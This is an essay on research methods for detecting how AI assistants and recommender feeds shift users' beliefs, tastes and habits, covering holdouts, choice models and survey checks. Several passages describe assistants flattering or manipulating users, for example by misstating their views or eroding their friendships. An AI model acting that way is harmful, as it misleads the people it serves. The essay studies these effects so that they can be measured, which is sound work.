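Suppose people rate their independence at 7 in both January and June. The traditional way to check whether their standard has changed is to ask them in June to rate their January selves again. If they now say 9, their standard has moved by 2 points and their independence has fallen by 2. This check relies on memory, which can be biased. At the end of their study, Jakesch and colleagues asked people what they had thought of social media before it began. Because people had been randomly assigned to assistants,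 the groups' recollections should have matched on average, but they differed by 0.14 SD depending on the assistant used. People seem to have adjusted their memories towards their new opinions.

A safer check is to have everyone rate the same short descriptions of other people in every survey. One description might be of Anna, who asks a chatbot to draft her emails and then corrects them. If users rate Anna's independence at 4 in January and 6 in June while the control group stays at 4, their standard has loosened by 2 points. This assumes that people judge themselves by the same standard as they judge Anna. Where possible, researchers should also test performance. In Rani and colleagues' study, 18 of the 67 participants went from doubting the chatbot to crediting it with teaching them to spot false news, over the same weeks that the group's unaided accuracy fell.

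Panel conditioning is a change in people caused by surveying them. Jakesch and colleagues did not measure participants' opinions beforehand because people who have just stated an opinion may feel committed to it, which would hide the assistant's effect. Questions can also change behaviour. In the study of college students, those who used ChatGPT with a reflection step scored half as high on a measure of self-serving bias as those who used ChatGPT alone (0.21 against 0.42). A monthly survey about relying on AI might similarly make people rely on it less.

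To check for panel conditioning, researchers can ask only a random half of each group the baseline questions. Suppose the AI and control groups end up 0.20 SD apart among people who weren't asked these questions, and 0.12 SD apart among those who were. Then asking the baseline questions reduced the measured effect by 0.08 SD. Being asked can also shift everyone's answers equally, but that shift cancels out when the groups are compared.

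The check needs a large sample because it compares two differences, each with its own random error. With four equal groups, detecting a gap of d standard deviations takes about 31 / d² people per group, or about 4,900 per group for a gap of 0.08. A smaller study can rule out only large distortions. Asking the baseline questions weeks in advance, as Williams-Ceci and colleagues did, probably reduces conditioning but doesn't show how much remains.

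### Telling learning from unwanted influence

A shift that remains after these checks may still be harmless, because anyone who uses an assistant for a year will learn things and ought to change some of their beliefs as a result.

*BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) distinguishes people who change their minds because of new evidence from those who change them because a model keeps nudging them. Its benchmark scores language models on written and machine-generated conversation histories, so the results don't measure changes in real users. But researchers can apply the same distinction to people by randomly varying the evidence and testing whether the shift varies with it.

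Chatbots appear to reduce belief in conspiracy theories through the evidence they present. Rani and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which talking to a chatbot reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by 22%, but the effect disappeared when the chatbot had to argue without counterevidence. With autocomplete, part of the effect on opinions probably comes from how the arguments are presented. In the experiment on standardised testing, people's opinions moved more when they saw the assistant's arguments as suggestions while typing than when they read them as a plain list before writing. Dolan also reports a shift among the roughly 30% of users who accepted none of the suggested text. People may also think harder about an argument that appears while they are writing a sentence, which would be closer to learning.

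Beliefs are easier to score for accuracy when the question has a right answer. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people with a misconception about economics answered a question, talked to ChatGPT for three rounds and answered again. The researchers scored the answers by how close they came to the consensus among economists. Accuracy scores don't work for opinions on the death penalty, and they can miss a loss of skill. Rani and colleagues' participants became more accurate about the items they discussed but no better at judging new ones.

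Preferences and habits aren't true or false, and they often don't rest on evidence, so the remaining test is whether people still accept the change once they know what caused it. But people may not believe the explanation. When Williams-Ceci and colleagues told participants after the writing task that the assistant had been biased, participants' opinions didn't move back. They may have endorsed their new views, or they may have thought that the bias had affected only other people. Researchers could make these answers more informative by also asking people, before any exposure, which changes they would welcome and which they would object to. If people say in January that they don't want to see less of their friends, but in December are content to be seeing less of them, researchers need to explain the change in attitude as well as the change in habit.

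### Situational disempowerment

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) defines disempowerment using both accuracy and a person's own values. A person is situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't true to their values, or their actions don't fit those values. An interaction with an AI is disempowering to the extent that it moves someone in any of these directions. Most of the paper's analysis concerns Anthropic's assistant Claude.

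Their example is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince them that the forest is scrubland, pressure them into ranking jobs above wildlife when that isn't their real ranking, or draft a public comment for them that misstates their view. The researchers use "values" to mean deep principles that hold across situations and that each person has to discover for themselves.

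Under this definition, neither changing someone's behaviour nor deferring to an authority is disempowering in itself. Losing a skill counts only if the person needs it to see the world accurately or to judge and act by their values, so someone who uses GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars isn't disempowered. Transcripts rarely show what a person values, so when the researchers classified 1.5 million conversations, they mostly rated the potential for disempowerment. They counted it as actual when they found signs such as a user regretting a message the assistant had written.

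One objection is that the definition depends on whether a belief is true, not on how the person came to hold it. A user counts as disempowered if an assistant passes on the best available evidence and that evidence turns out to be wrong, but not, at least as far as beliefs go, if the assistant flatters them into a belief that happens to be true. Testing whether the user's beliefs are sensitive to evidence would handle both cases more sensibly.

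The treatment of skills is also questionable. A lasting decline of the kind Rani and colleagues looked for would count, because judging news is part of seeing the world accurately. Giving up sooner on fraction problems probably wouldn't count. But people don't know in advance which abilities they will need, and a habit of giving up could affect many later decisions without making any one of them inauthentic.

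Regret is an unreliable measure. Someone who fully adopts a false belief sees nothing to regret, while someone who made a choice true to their values may regret it because it turned out badly. Sharma and colleagues accept that a conversation may be harmful even without signs such as regret.

The most serious objection to using a person's own values as the standard when studying drift is that those values can change, just as the preferences behind engagement scores can. If a year of conversations changes someone's values, their actions will fit the new values, and no single conversation will look disempowering. To detect this, a researcher would need a record of what the person valued before they started using the assistant, which a single transcript doesn't contain.

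## Telling changed preferences from changed options

For most people, the only record of what they preferred a year ago is a log of what they clicked. But clicks depend on both what the person wanted and what the system offered, which are hard to separate in recommender logs. As *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) points out, the recommender's earlier estimate of an item's appeal affects whether the item appears, where in the list and to whom.

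### A simple choice model

Give each item a weight, a number for how attractive a person finds it. The choice set is everything the person is shown at the moment of choosing. In the simplest model, the chance of choosing an item is its share of the total weight on offer:

chance of choosing an item = its weight / summed weights of everything shown

Suppose that in January a feed shows ten items at a time, three of them about politics, and 30% of a user's clicks go to politics. If each item's share of clicks is proportional to its weight and every non-political item has a weight of 1, each political item must also have a weight of 1, because 3 / (3 + 7) is 30%. By June, five of the ten items are political and politics gets 50% of the clicks. The weight is still 1, because 5 / (5 + 5) is 50%, so only the feed has changed. If politics instead gets 60% of the clicks in June, the weight w has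 to satisfy 5w / (5w + 5) = 0.6, which gives 1.5. The user now finds a political item 1.5 times as attractive as a non-political one.

The weights are relative, so 1.5 could mean that the user likes politics more or likes everything else less. Researchers can sometimes tell which by treating "click nothing" as one more option with a fixed weight. The model also assumes that the ratio between two items' weights doesn't depend on what else is on the screen. This assumption fails when items are near copies of each other. If the two extra political stories in June cover the same debate as the first three, the user might go on giving politics 30% of their clicks. The formula would then give a weight of 0.43, wrongly suggesting a large fall in interest.

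An item's position also affects how often people click it. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, gave more than 80 people a browser extension that randomly rearranged their search results, and collected about 57,000 queries over five months. Moving Google's first result down one place cut its clicks by 42% on average, and moving it down two places cut them by more than half. In a log that left out positions, this would look like a loss of interest. Researchers can correct for it by multiplying each weight by a factor for the item's position, but they need some random reordering to estimate the factors, and factors from a search page may not apply to a feed.

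### Recording and controlling what people see

The model needs a log of every item shown, including those the person ignored. Without one, a missing click may mean either that the person wasn't interested or that they never saw the item, as *Improving Sequential Recommenders through Counterfactual Augmentation of System Exposure* (2025) notes. Many logs are less complete than they look. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) audits a news recommender using 95,143 logged recommendations, but the logs contain the system's ranked lists, not what appeared on anyone's screen. If someone read the top three headlines and closed the app, the log makes it look as though they rejected the rest. Researchers who run their own platform can avoid this problem. *WatchLens* (2026) describes a video site built for experiments that stores what was on offer alongside every user action.

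Complete logging requires storage and sacrifices some privacy, since a list of everything a person has seen is sensitive. It also doesn't fully separate changed preferences from changed options, because the recommender chooses which political stories to show. If it gets better at picking the ones a user likes, the weight for politics will rise even if the user's interest in politics doesn't.

Showing some items at random removes the recommender's influence over those items. *KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) did this on the Chinese video app Kuaishou. For about two weeks, the app sometimes replaced a recommended video with one drawn at random from a pool of 7,583, without users knowing. The published data cover 27,285 users and about 1.19 million random videos, or roughly 43 per person. If 5% of the pool were political, each person would have seen about two political videos among their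 random ones. That is enough to measure the average taste of a large group, but too few to follow one person's. The study also started with over 200,000 users and dropped everyone who had seen fewer than ten random videos, which probably left the heavier users.

Random items also make a feed worse. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports an experiment on an Indian video platform that gave 2 million users a feed of random posts and left 6 million on the usual algorithm. Over a month, users with the random feed spent 35% less time on the platform and viewed 27% fewer "toxic" posts, meaning abusive posts about India's Muslim minority. But they became 18% more likely to share a toxic post when they saw one. A survey found no difference in political attitudes and was precise enough to rule out a gap of 5 percentage points. Kalra concludes that users' tastes hardly changed when their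 options did, and that users went looking for the posts the new feed no longer showed them.

This is good evidence that a month of different options doesn't substantially change political attitudes. In the choice model, the 18% rise would look like a growing taste for toxic posts, but if people had sought out some of those posts, the set they chose from was no longer random. Kalra also estimates that 1% less exposure reduces toxic sharing by only 0.16%. That estimate comes from a model that assumes users' tastes are fixed, so it can't show whether those tastes would have shifted over a year.

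Platforms could keep most of the benefit of randomizing the whole feed, with much less disruption, by randomizing perhaps one item in a hundred. They could also show every user the same fixed menu of, say, ten items in the feed every three months. If politics rises from 30% of choices on that menu to 45%, the weight users give it relative to the other items must have risen.

*SimUSER* (2025) tries a similar design in simulation. Fifty agents run by a language model browsed a film site that recommended only action and horror, and they rated 500 randomly selected films after 5, 20 and 50 pages. Their ratings of those two genres rose, especially after 20 pages. But the agents aren't people, and the language model may just reproduce exposure effects described in its training data.

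Test menus are harder to run with people. A headline from January is stale by April, and anyone who picked it has already read the story. Researchers can instead write two menus of undated items, show each to a random half of the group in January and swap them in April. Any difference in appeal between the menus then cancels out when the change is averaged across both halves. But the result applies only to the kinds of items on the menus, and each test takes up a page that the platform would rather fill with its own recommendations.

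### Reweighting the log

When the recommender already chooses items partly at random, researchers can correct the log with inverse-probability weighting, which divides each logged choice by the probability that the recommender would show that item to that person.

Suppose 1,000 politics fans click a story 40% of the time they see it, and 1,000 other users click it 10% of the time. If everyone saw it, the click rate would be 25%. In January, the recommender shows the story to half the fans and 5% of the others. In June, it shows a similar story to half of each group.

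| | Views | Clicks | Raw click rate | Reweighted click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 500 fans, 50 others | 200 + 5 | 37% | (200/0.5 + 5/0.05) / 2,000 = 25% |
| June | 500 fans, 500 others | 200 + 50 | 25% | (200/0.5 + 50/0.5) / 2,000 = 25% |

The raw click rate fell by 12 points although nobody's taste changed, and reweighting removes the false drop.

The correction relies heavily on rare events. In January, each click from the second group stands for 20 people, so if eight people in that group had clicked instead of five, the estimate would have been 28%. This variance is a well-known weakness. The method also fails entirely for items that the recommender had no chance of showing to some people, and it needs probabilities that platforms may not record or publish. Kuaishou, for example, kept the probability of inserting a random video secret for commercial reasons.

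Instead of reweighting, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, fitted a version of the choice model to 35 days of viewing by about 2 million American Netflix users. The model weights each title by what the user has watched before, adds a bonus if Netflix recommends it, and includes watching nothing as an option. To separate the bonus from taste, they assume that after accounting for the information the recommender uses, the remaining variation in what it shows is as good as random.

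One study compared people to whom Netflix recommended a title with average users to whom it did not. The first group was more likely to watch the title anyway, which accounted for 51.3% of the difference in the chance of watching. Another 41.9% arose because a recommendation has more effect on the people Netflix aims it at, and only 6.8% was the effect it would have on anyone.

The researchers also ran a five-week experiment with about 1 million users in each of eight groups, in which Netflix randomly made some kinds of title more prominent and others less so. The model's predictions of what people would watch instead correlated at 0.86 with what they did watch. This is unusually strong validation of the model's account of how people respond to options over a few weeks, though most of the team worked for Netflix. The 51.3% is less useful for measuring drift because it is based on users' current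 tastes. If years of recommendations helped to form those tastes, the figure includes that influence.

Researchers can ask people about their preferences off the platform, where the recommender doesn't limit their options, but this has the problems of surveys and requires linking each person's answers to their log. Researchers also have to ask more than once. The data in the news audit include only each user's current stated interests, so they can't show whether those interests changed.

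### Habit and taste

People tend to repeat their choices even when their options stay the same. They may have a stable taste for an option, or choosing it once may make them more likely to choose it again. Econometricians call the second explanation state dependence, or often habit, though they use "habit" more loosely than psychologists do, since it can also cover the trouble of switching.

The difference matters because a temporary push has lasting effects only under state dependence. If a feed promotes an assistant for a week, people with stable tastes will go back to their old behaviour, while people who form habits may keep using it.

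Stable differences between people can look like the effect of past use. Suppose that in one group, half the people use an assistant on 90% of days and the other half on 10%, regardless of what they did the day before. In a second group, everyone has an 82% chance of using it if they used it yesterday and an 18% chance if they didn't. In both groups, half the people use it on any given day, and 82% of those people use it again the next day.

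The order of choices distinguishes the two groups. Over four days, a person might use the assistant on only the first two days, or on only the first and third. In the first group, these patterns are equally common because only the number of days matters. In the second group, use on the first two days is about 21 times as common as use on the first and third. *Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes* (2026) gives a general test based on this idea. If people have stable types and the conditions they face stay the same, reordering the periods shouldn't change how likely a sequence is. Failing the test doesn't prove that people form habits, because someone might use an assistant three days in a row to meet a deadline, or their taste might be changing.

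*Dynamic Panel Multinomial Logit Models* (2026) extends the choice model with a term that makes repeating the last choice more likely, alongside each person's lasting preferences. Estimating both requires data on the same people over several periods. According to *Dynamic Consumer Demand at Large Scale* (2026), leaving out the repetition term tends to make habit look like indifference to price. Similarly, a researcher might mistake habit for satisfaction when users stay with an assistant after it gets worse.

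The most convincing way to detect state dependence is to change people's choices at random and see what they do afterwards. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2025) did this with American users of Google's search engine in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*. Requiring people to make an active choice between search engines raised the share of Microsoft's Bing by only 1.1 percentage points, so the effort of switching explains little of Google's lead. But when the researchers paid people to use Bing for two weeks, 33% preferred to keep it. These people also thought better of its quality than before, so at least part of the effect was a changed belief. The researchers also changed some people's default to Bing, and many didn't switch back, which they attribute to inattention. A log would show all these people repeating their choices, but not their different reasons for doing so.

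### When earlier choices build later options

On a personalised feed, users' past choices help determine the options they see. Suppose a user's weight for politics stays at 1.5, and each week the feed shows politics in proportion to last week's clicks. The feed starts with 30% politics, which gets 39% of the clicks. The next week's feed is therefore 39% politics, which gets 49% of the clicks. By the sixth week, the feed is 76% politics.

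The choice model correctly gives a weight of 1.5 every week. A researcher who looked only at this weight would report that nothing had changed, although the user now reads far more politics because the feed's rule turned a mild taste into a feed full of it. Adjusting for options removes this effect, because the system acts partly through the options it shows. Researchers should therefore report the change in exposure and the change in weight separately. In a real case, people who tried X's algorithm followed accounts that changed their later options.

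Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) traced such a loop on a large Chinese short-video app in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*. For a week in 2022, the app gave a random 10% of its users a slightly higher chance of seeing a clip in which a celebrity urged them to go to sleep. The boost applied only between 1 and 5 a.m. and ended once the app had served a user one clip. Late-night use rose by 14.75% in the group assigned to the boost and was still 3.6% higher eight weeks after the campaign.

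The researchers attribute this mainly to the recommender, which learned from people's reactions that some wanted more entertainment. To separate options from responses, they write the amount of a category that people play as the amount recommended times the conversion rate, the fraction of recommended videos that people play. Their figures for the eight weeks after the campaign are changes relative to the control group's level.

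| Category | Share of recommendations | Share of videos played |
|---|---|---|
| Games | +3.89% | +4.32% |
| Reading and books | −2.41% | −2.37% |
| Technology and digital products | −0.24% (not significant) | −1.58% |

For videos about games and books, changes in what the feed offered account for nearly all of the change in what people played. The feed offered about as much technology as before, but people played less of it, which looks like a change in preference. The drop could also have happened because the recommender picked technology videos that suited them less well.

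Conversion rates rose in almost every category, and the same two explanations apply. The largest gains were in categories that fans of celebrity content already watched, as expected if the recommender had updated its model of each user. But a celebrity clip could also have increased people's interest in those categories. Giving users a test menu before and after the campaign would have helped to separate the two explanations. The size of the effect should also be interpreted with caution, because only about 18% of the assigned group saw a clip, compared with 2% of the control group.

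A narrow feed can also limit what people find out about their own tastes. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models a consumer who learns their tastes from what they have consumed. If two things always come together, more experience doesn't help the consumer work out which one they enjoy. Someone whose feed only ever pairs politics with outrage may avoid politics without knowing whether they would like a calm version. Their clicks would show a stable preference that a few randomly chosen items might change.

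### The choice set of an assistant

Even when an assistant gives only one answer, the user has a choice, because they can accept it, ask again or do something else. Suppose someone asks an assistant what to cook 100 times in the spring, and it suggests a vegetarian dish 20 times and a meat dish 80 times. They cook 70% of the suggestions of either kind, so 20% of the resulting meals are vegetarian. In the autumn, the assistant suggests vegetarian dishes 60 times out of 100, and they still cook 70% of each kind. The vegetarian share of meals has tripled to 60%, but the acceptance rates haven't changed, so the evidence points to changed options. If acceptance of vegetarian dishes had risen to 85% while acceptance of meat dishes stayed at 70%, a change in taste would be more likely.

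When an answer names several options, those options are the choice set, and their order may matter as it does on a search page. Researchers can estimate how likely each option was to appear by submitting the same request many times and counting how often the assistant names it. They can then use those probabilities to reweight the user's choices. This requires the same version of the model and the same stored memory of the user that produced the original answer, so the company usually has to do it, soon after the conversation.

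Users also shape an assistant's options more directly than a feed's, through what they ask for. A person who types "quick vegetarian dinner" has already made the main choice, so accepting the suggestion adds little information. Researchers can capture the choice earlier by asking people what they would cook before showing them the assistant's answer. An assistant also describes and argues for its suggestions, which can make a dish more appealing for one evening without any lasting change in taste. A test menu for assistant users should therefore list the options in plain, identical wording, outside the conversation.

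## Long experiments run by the provider

A company that runs a feed or an assistant can give all its users identical options at any time. It can also choose at random who gets a feature and keep that assignment for years. Several companies have run such experiments on millions of people, mostly to find out how many ads users will tolerate. The same designs would work for measuring preferences, beliefs and habits, but the companies have mainly measured clicks, hours of use and revenue.

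### Holdouts

To create a holdout, a company usually applies a hash, a formula that turns each user's ID into an effectively random number. If it holds out everyone whose number falls in the lowest half per cent, each person stays in the same group for as long as they keep the account. Facebook began doing this with ads in 2013. It assigns people when they join, and 0.5% of them never see ads in their feed. Kellogg Insight's *Everyone hates ads on social media. Or do they?* puts the group at roughly 14.5 million people. Nobody in the holdout has earlier exposure that could hide an effect. New members keep joining both groups, so the company can compare people who have spent one year or nine on each version.

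In spring 2022, Collis and his co-authors, most of whom worked at Meta, used this holdout to test whether ads change how much people value Facebook. They offered 53,083 users in 13 countries a random sum between $5 and $100 to deactivate their accounts for a month, and later made the offer for real to a small random share of those who accepted. The median user wanted $31.95 in the group without ads and $31.04 in the group with them. The study could reliably detect a difference of $3.18, and it found no detectable difference overall or among new or long-standing users. But according to Collis, users who saw ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook. A company that tracked only time would probably have concluded that ads made Facebook less valuable to people, and it would have missed the drop in use if it had measured only value.

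Twitter kept 1% of its users worldwide on a chronological feed when it introduced personalised ranking in 2016. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) compared this group, which had nearly 2 million daily active accounts, with a sample of users on the ranked feed. In six of seven countries, ranking increased the reach of tweets from the main right-wing party more than those from the main left-wing party. In Canada, it raised the reach of Liberal politicians' tweets by 43% and that of Conservatives' tweets by 167%. The study measured what people saw, so it doesn't show whether their views changed.

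Twitter would have had to survey both groups to find that out. In the Facebook study, 2.4% of the people with ads who saw the survey invitation completed the survey, compared with 3.1% of those without ads. At those rates, a platform would need to show the invitation to between 50,000 and 65,000 people per group to get the 1,570 answers needed to detect a shift of 0.1 SD, which a large platform can easily do. The unequal response rates are a bigger problem, because the people who answer may differ between the groups even though the people assigned to them did not.

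A holdout also can't isolate people from everyone else. Users in Twitter's holdout still saw posts shared by people on the ranked feed, which Huszár and colleagues expect to have made the groups more alike. This could matter a great deal for beliefs. If an algorithm moves most people by 0.20 SD and a quarter of that reaches the holdout through friends, the measured difference will be only 0.15 SD. Twitter also used the differences between the groups to improve its ranking, so the treatment changed over the years, partly in response to the experiment.

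How long a holdout needs to run depends on how slowly people react, which is hard to know in advance. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports a 21-month experiment on nearly 35 million listeners of the music service Pandora. Nine test groups, each with 1% of listeners, heard different numbers of ads, and a control group of 10% heard the usual number. The heaviest schedule delivered 84% more ads per hour than the lightest. The differences in listening between the groups grew for a year and mostly leveled off after 12 to 15 months. In the final month, the group with the most ads listened 2.9% less than the control group, and the group with the fewest listened 1.8% more. A test of a month or two could have underestimated the effect by a factor of three.

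Keeping people on an old version for that long is expensive because the company has to maintain two versions and give up whatever the new one would have earned from the holdout group. *SQR* (2018), a paper on how to run online experiments, warns that companies learn nothing from most long holdouts. It recommends them only when the company strongly believes that people will respond differently over time. Suspected drift meets that condition, but the company still has to decide at the start which outcomes to measure and when.

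### Giving both groups the same version again

If a new feed raises clicks for a year, the holdout will show the rise but not its cause. Users may have changed, or the feed may offer more things to click on. Hohnhold and colleagues faced this problem at Google when they studied ads blindness, or learned inattention to ads. Most of the methods companies now use to separate the two explanations come from their 2015 study.

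Each experiment began with a pre-period, in which both groups received the same version, to check that random assignment had produced similar groups. Then one group received a changed version, for example with more ads, usually for about three months. In the post-period that followed, both groups received the original version again. Since everyone now saw the same kind of results page, any remaining difference had to come from how the earlier months had changed people. Companies routinely compare groups on identical versions, but they normally treat a difference as a sign of a fault in their testing software.

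In an invented example, people shown more ads click on 5.0% of them during the test, and the control group clicks on 6.0%. In the post-period, the figures are 5.7% and 6.0%. The remaining 0.3-point gap is learned inattention. The other 0.7 points of the gap during the test probably arose because the extra ads were less relevant.

The main drawback of a post-period is that it measures the change only after the treatment has ended, when the change may have started to fade. Post-periods also work less well for personalised feeds, because even when both groups return to the same software, it shows them different posts based on the clicks and followed accounts it recorded during the treatment. The remaining gap between the groups then combines a change in the users with a change in the recommender's data about them. A company could separate the two by putting the same fixed set of items in everyone's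 feed during the post-period.

### Comparing old and new users on the same day

Google's team also found a way to measure the change while it was happening. One group received the new version every day. Each day, the system drew a fresh random sample from a large pool of other users and gave them the new version for that day only. On any given day, both groups saw the same version, but one had months of experience with it and the other had almost none. Google identified users by their browser cookies, so the team called this the cookie cookie-day method.

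Hohnhold's team used it to follow the ten changes to ad load and ranking whose effects levelled off over time, and found that a single learning rate described all ten reasonably well. Colleagues asked whether the results might reflect a peculiarity of browsers that keep their cookies for months. The team thought this unlikely, because the quality of the ads people had seen reliably predicted how their clicking would change, and there is no obvious reason why ad quality would predict a fault in the cookies. The team had also confirmed that stronger treatments produced larger effects. In 2011, Google changed the formula that ranks ads in its auction to account for the long-term effect of showing each one.

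LinkedIn repeated the design with member IDs, which last longer than cookies. *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (Yan, Tiwana and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which each test group had about a million members, who saw a fixed density of ads. The comparison pool had about 50 million members, who saw that density only 0.42% of the time. After three months, the learned change in clicks and revenue was much smaller than the immediate effect. At Pandora, the change that built up later was at least twice as large as the effect visible in the first months, but the studies measured different outcomes, and most of LinkedIn's effects were still growing at the time of the report. Daily visitors' behavior had settled quickly, while that of members who rarely visited was still changing, so a short study of heavy users could wrongly suggest that drift has stopped.

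Another version of this design gives the feature to different groups at different times. For example, a provider could stagger the release of a feature that lets an assistant remember earlier conversations, and count each user's weekly personal conversations with it. The figures are invented.

| Group | Week 1 | Week 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory from week 1 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| Memory from week 12 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
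| No memory | 2.0 | 2.6 |

In week 12, people who have had the memory feature for 11 weeks have 0.8 more personal conversations than people without it. People who have just received it have 0.4 more, which is its immediate effect. The remaining 0.4 measures the learned change.

### Difference-in-differences

Most A/B tests have only two groups, and switching extra groups over on a schedule complicates the testing system. Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and Primacy*, propose estimating the learned change from an ordinary test at Microsoft. If T is the average outcome in the group with the feature and C the average in the control group, their estimate for week t is:

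learned change = (T in week t − T in week 1) − (C in week t − C in week 1)

In the table, conversations rose by 1.1 between weeks 1 and 12 in the group with memory and by 0.6 in the group without it. The estimated learned change is the difference, 0.5.

The estimate from the group that received memory late is 0.4. The estimates differ because the immediate effect of memory grew from 0.3 in week 1 to 0.4 in week 12. Perhaps week 12 fell in exam season, when an assistant that remembers users' worries is more useful. The two-group method assumes that the immediate effect stays constant, so it counts the extra 0.1 as learning. Sadeghi and colleagues consider large errors of this kind rare in practice, but their examples last days or weeks. The assumption is harder to defend over a year that includes holidays and an election.

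In return, the method needs fewer people, because it uses only two groups and compares each group with its own past behaviour. If the correlation between a person's behaviour in any two weeks is 0.5, a design that switches a new group over every week for 12 weeks needs 6.5 times as many users as the two-group method for the same precision. A company that only needs an answer for week 12 can use the three groups in the table, which takes 1.5 times as many users as the two-group method.

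Microsoft's examples mostly involve novelty effects. When the company replaced the Outlook button on the MSN home page with one that opened its Mail app, clicks on the button rose by 28%, then fell day after day. The experimenters believe people were clicking by mistake until they learned what the button did. The estimator detected the decline (p = 0.0083), but that doesn't show it can detect a belief changing over a year.

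Researchers who use the formula to measure beliefs should also change its starting point. It ignores anything that happens in the first week, when a new assistant may have its largest influence. They can estimate the whole shift the assistant caused by subtracting the answers each group gave before it arrived from the group's later answers.

### Predicting the long run from a short test

Companies that don't want to wait a year can try to predict the result using surrogates, early measurements that stand in for a later outcome. They first use data from past users they followed for a year to fit an equation that predicts the outcome at one year from measurements in the first month. The prediction is called a surrogate index. Then they run a one-month test, put each user's measurements into the equation, and compare the average prediction for the two groups.

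An index that predicts a later outcome from early measurements works only if the feature affects that outcome entirely through what was measured. In an invented example, past data show that people's satisfaction with their friendships, on a seven-point scale, is 0.01 lower for every extra ten minutes a week they spend with an assistant. A new, more flattering version raises use from 100 to 120 minutes a week, so the index predicts a fall of 0.02. But the flattery also makes friends seem harsh by comparison, which lowers satisfaction by another 0.15. The true fall is 0.17, and the index misses nearly nine-tenths of it because nobody measured how users felt about their friends' reactions. Testing more people would make the prediction more precise but wouldn't correct this error.

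Hohnhold and colleagues at Google built a model that used ad quality to predict how people's willingness to click would change, and it worked well for changes to ad load and ranking. The effects of changes to page layout were much harder to predict, perhaps because layout affects people in ways that ad quality doesn't capture.

Standard surrogate methods also assume that the treatment stops. This suits a job training course or a marketing campaign, but an assistant's memory feature keeps influencing people every week. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* extends the approach to treatments that continue. It predicts next period's surrogates from this period's, with the feature still switched on, and repeats the step until it reaches the date of interest. The researchers tested the method on two experiments on the Chinese messaging app WeChat, each with more than a million users, by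 predicting the later part of each experiment from the earlier part. It had 59.8% less bias than simpler forecasts. The method still assumes that the surrogates capture every route by which earlier exposure affects later behaviour.

For drift, the obvious improvement is to survey a sample of users in the first month about the beliefs and relationships that might change, and to include their answers among the surrogates. The company should then check the predictions against at least one year-long holdout, because the survey can't cover a path to drift that nobody thought of.

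### What a provider can hold out in an assistant

Memory is the easiest feature to hold out, since the provider can switch it off for a random group without changing anything else. Ending the experiment is harder, because if the company turns memory on for everyone, the assistant will have a great deal of stored information about users who had memory throughout and none about the others. Some of the 0.4 learned conversations in the table could come from this stored information. Switching memory off for both groups for a few weeks would give them the same product, although people who had come to rely on it would notice.

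A provider can also hold out a personality, meaning how warm, agreeable or talkative the assistant is. This is probably the most useful holdout for studying beliefs and relationships, given what Ibrahim and colleagues found about sycophantic chatbots. The same instructions can produce different behaviour in a new model, so the provider would have to measure how often each version agrees with users and adjust the instructions after every update.

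Model versions are the hardest thing to test with a holdout. Keeping an old model running ties up computing hardware. A new model also usually differs from the old one in knowledge, skill and tone, so a holdout would show the combined effect of an upgrade but not which part caused any drift. Some people in the holdout would also use a rival's newer model, which would narrow the gap between the groups.

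It is unclear whether any chatbot company has published the results of a long holdout like Facebook's. OpenAI took part in the 28-day ChatGPT experiment whose data Shi and colleagues analysed, but that experiment assigned participants to conversation topics instead of withholding a feature from ordinary users. Google DeepMind's personalisation experiment lasted five days.

### Objections to holdouts

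Some people object that a holdout deprives users of an improvement. The usual reply is that the company doesn't yet know whether the feature is better, and that companies often release features in stages anyway. This reply is weaker when the old version has a known fault, such as responding badly to users in crisis. The company can avoid the problem by giving safety fixes to both groups and withholding only the feature it wants to study.

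Consent is a more serious objection. No institutional review board, a committee that checks research on people for ethical problems, reviewed the Facebook ads study. Hiding ads is unlikely to hurt anyone, but keeping millions of people on an assistant that might be weakening their friendships could. The people at risk are those outside the holdout, who would be using the assistant whether or not anyone measured the effect, so abolishing the holdout would only remove the means of detecting harm. Running the experiment does oblige the company to act on what it learns, and it should decide in advance how much harm would make it withdraw the feature. Surveys about beliefs and relationships also need the participants' consent.

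The commercial objections to a holdout are that it costs revenue, takes up users who could be in other tests, and slows product changes. A small holdout reduces all three problems. On a platform with 100 million users, 0.5% is 500,000 people, and detecting a shift of 0.02 SD in something the logs record takes about 39,000. Google's experience with mobile ads suggests that long experiments can also pay for themselves.

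But Google was studying clicks on ads, which bring in money. A company has much less reason to pay for a study of whether its users still call their friends, and it may not want the answer on record. The company also controls what researchers can publish. Pandora let Goli and colleagues present their scientific results on condition that they not discuss the implications for company policy.

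## Experiments that assign people to use or stop using a system

Researchers outside a company can't set up a holdout, but they can pay people to change what they use. In a start design, they ask a random half of the non-users in a study to start using a system. In a stop design, also called a deactivation experiment, they ask a random half of current users to stop for a time. In a version design, everyone uses the system, and the researchers randomly assign each person a version.

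An experiment that assigns existing users to stop measures the effect of the weeks in which the groups' exposure differed, not everything that years of use have done. What remains of the earlier years is the same in both groups, so comparing them doesn't reveal it. Assigning new users to start for the same length of time gives the same estimate. In the earlier example, a system moved a belief by 0.01 SD a week. If 10% of the accumulated influence fades each week, new users gain 0.052 SD in seven weeks, and long-standing users who stop lose the same amount. If nothing fades, new users move 0.07 SD, while long-standing users who stop stay where they are and those who continue move another 0.07 SD.

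Experiments that assign people to start or stop using the same system can give different results. Starting may change something that remains after people stop, such as a list of followed accounts. New users may also show a novelty effect. People who stop may go through withdrawal, becoming irritated or working more slowly because they have lost something they rely on, which wouldn't happen to people who never had the system. The people available to start also differ from those available to stop.

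### Switching X's algorithm on and off

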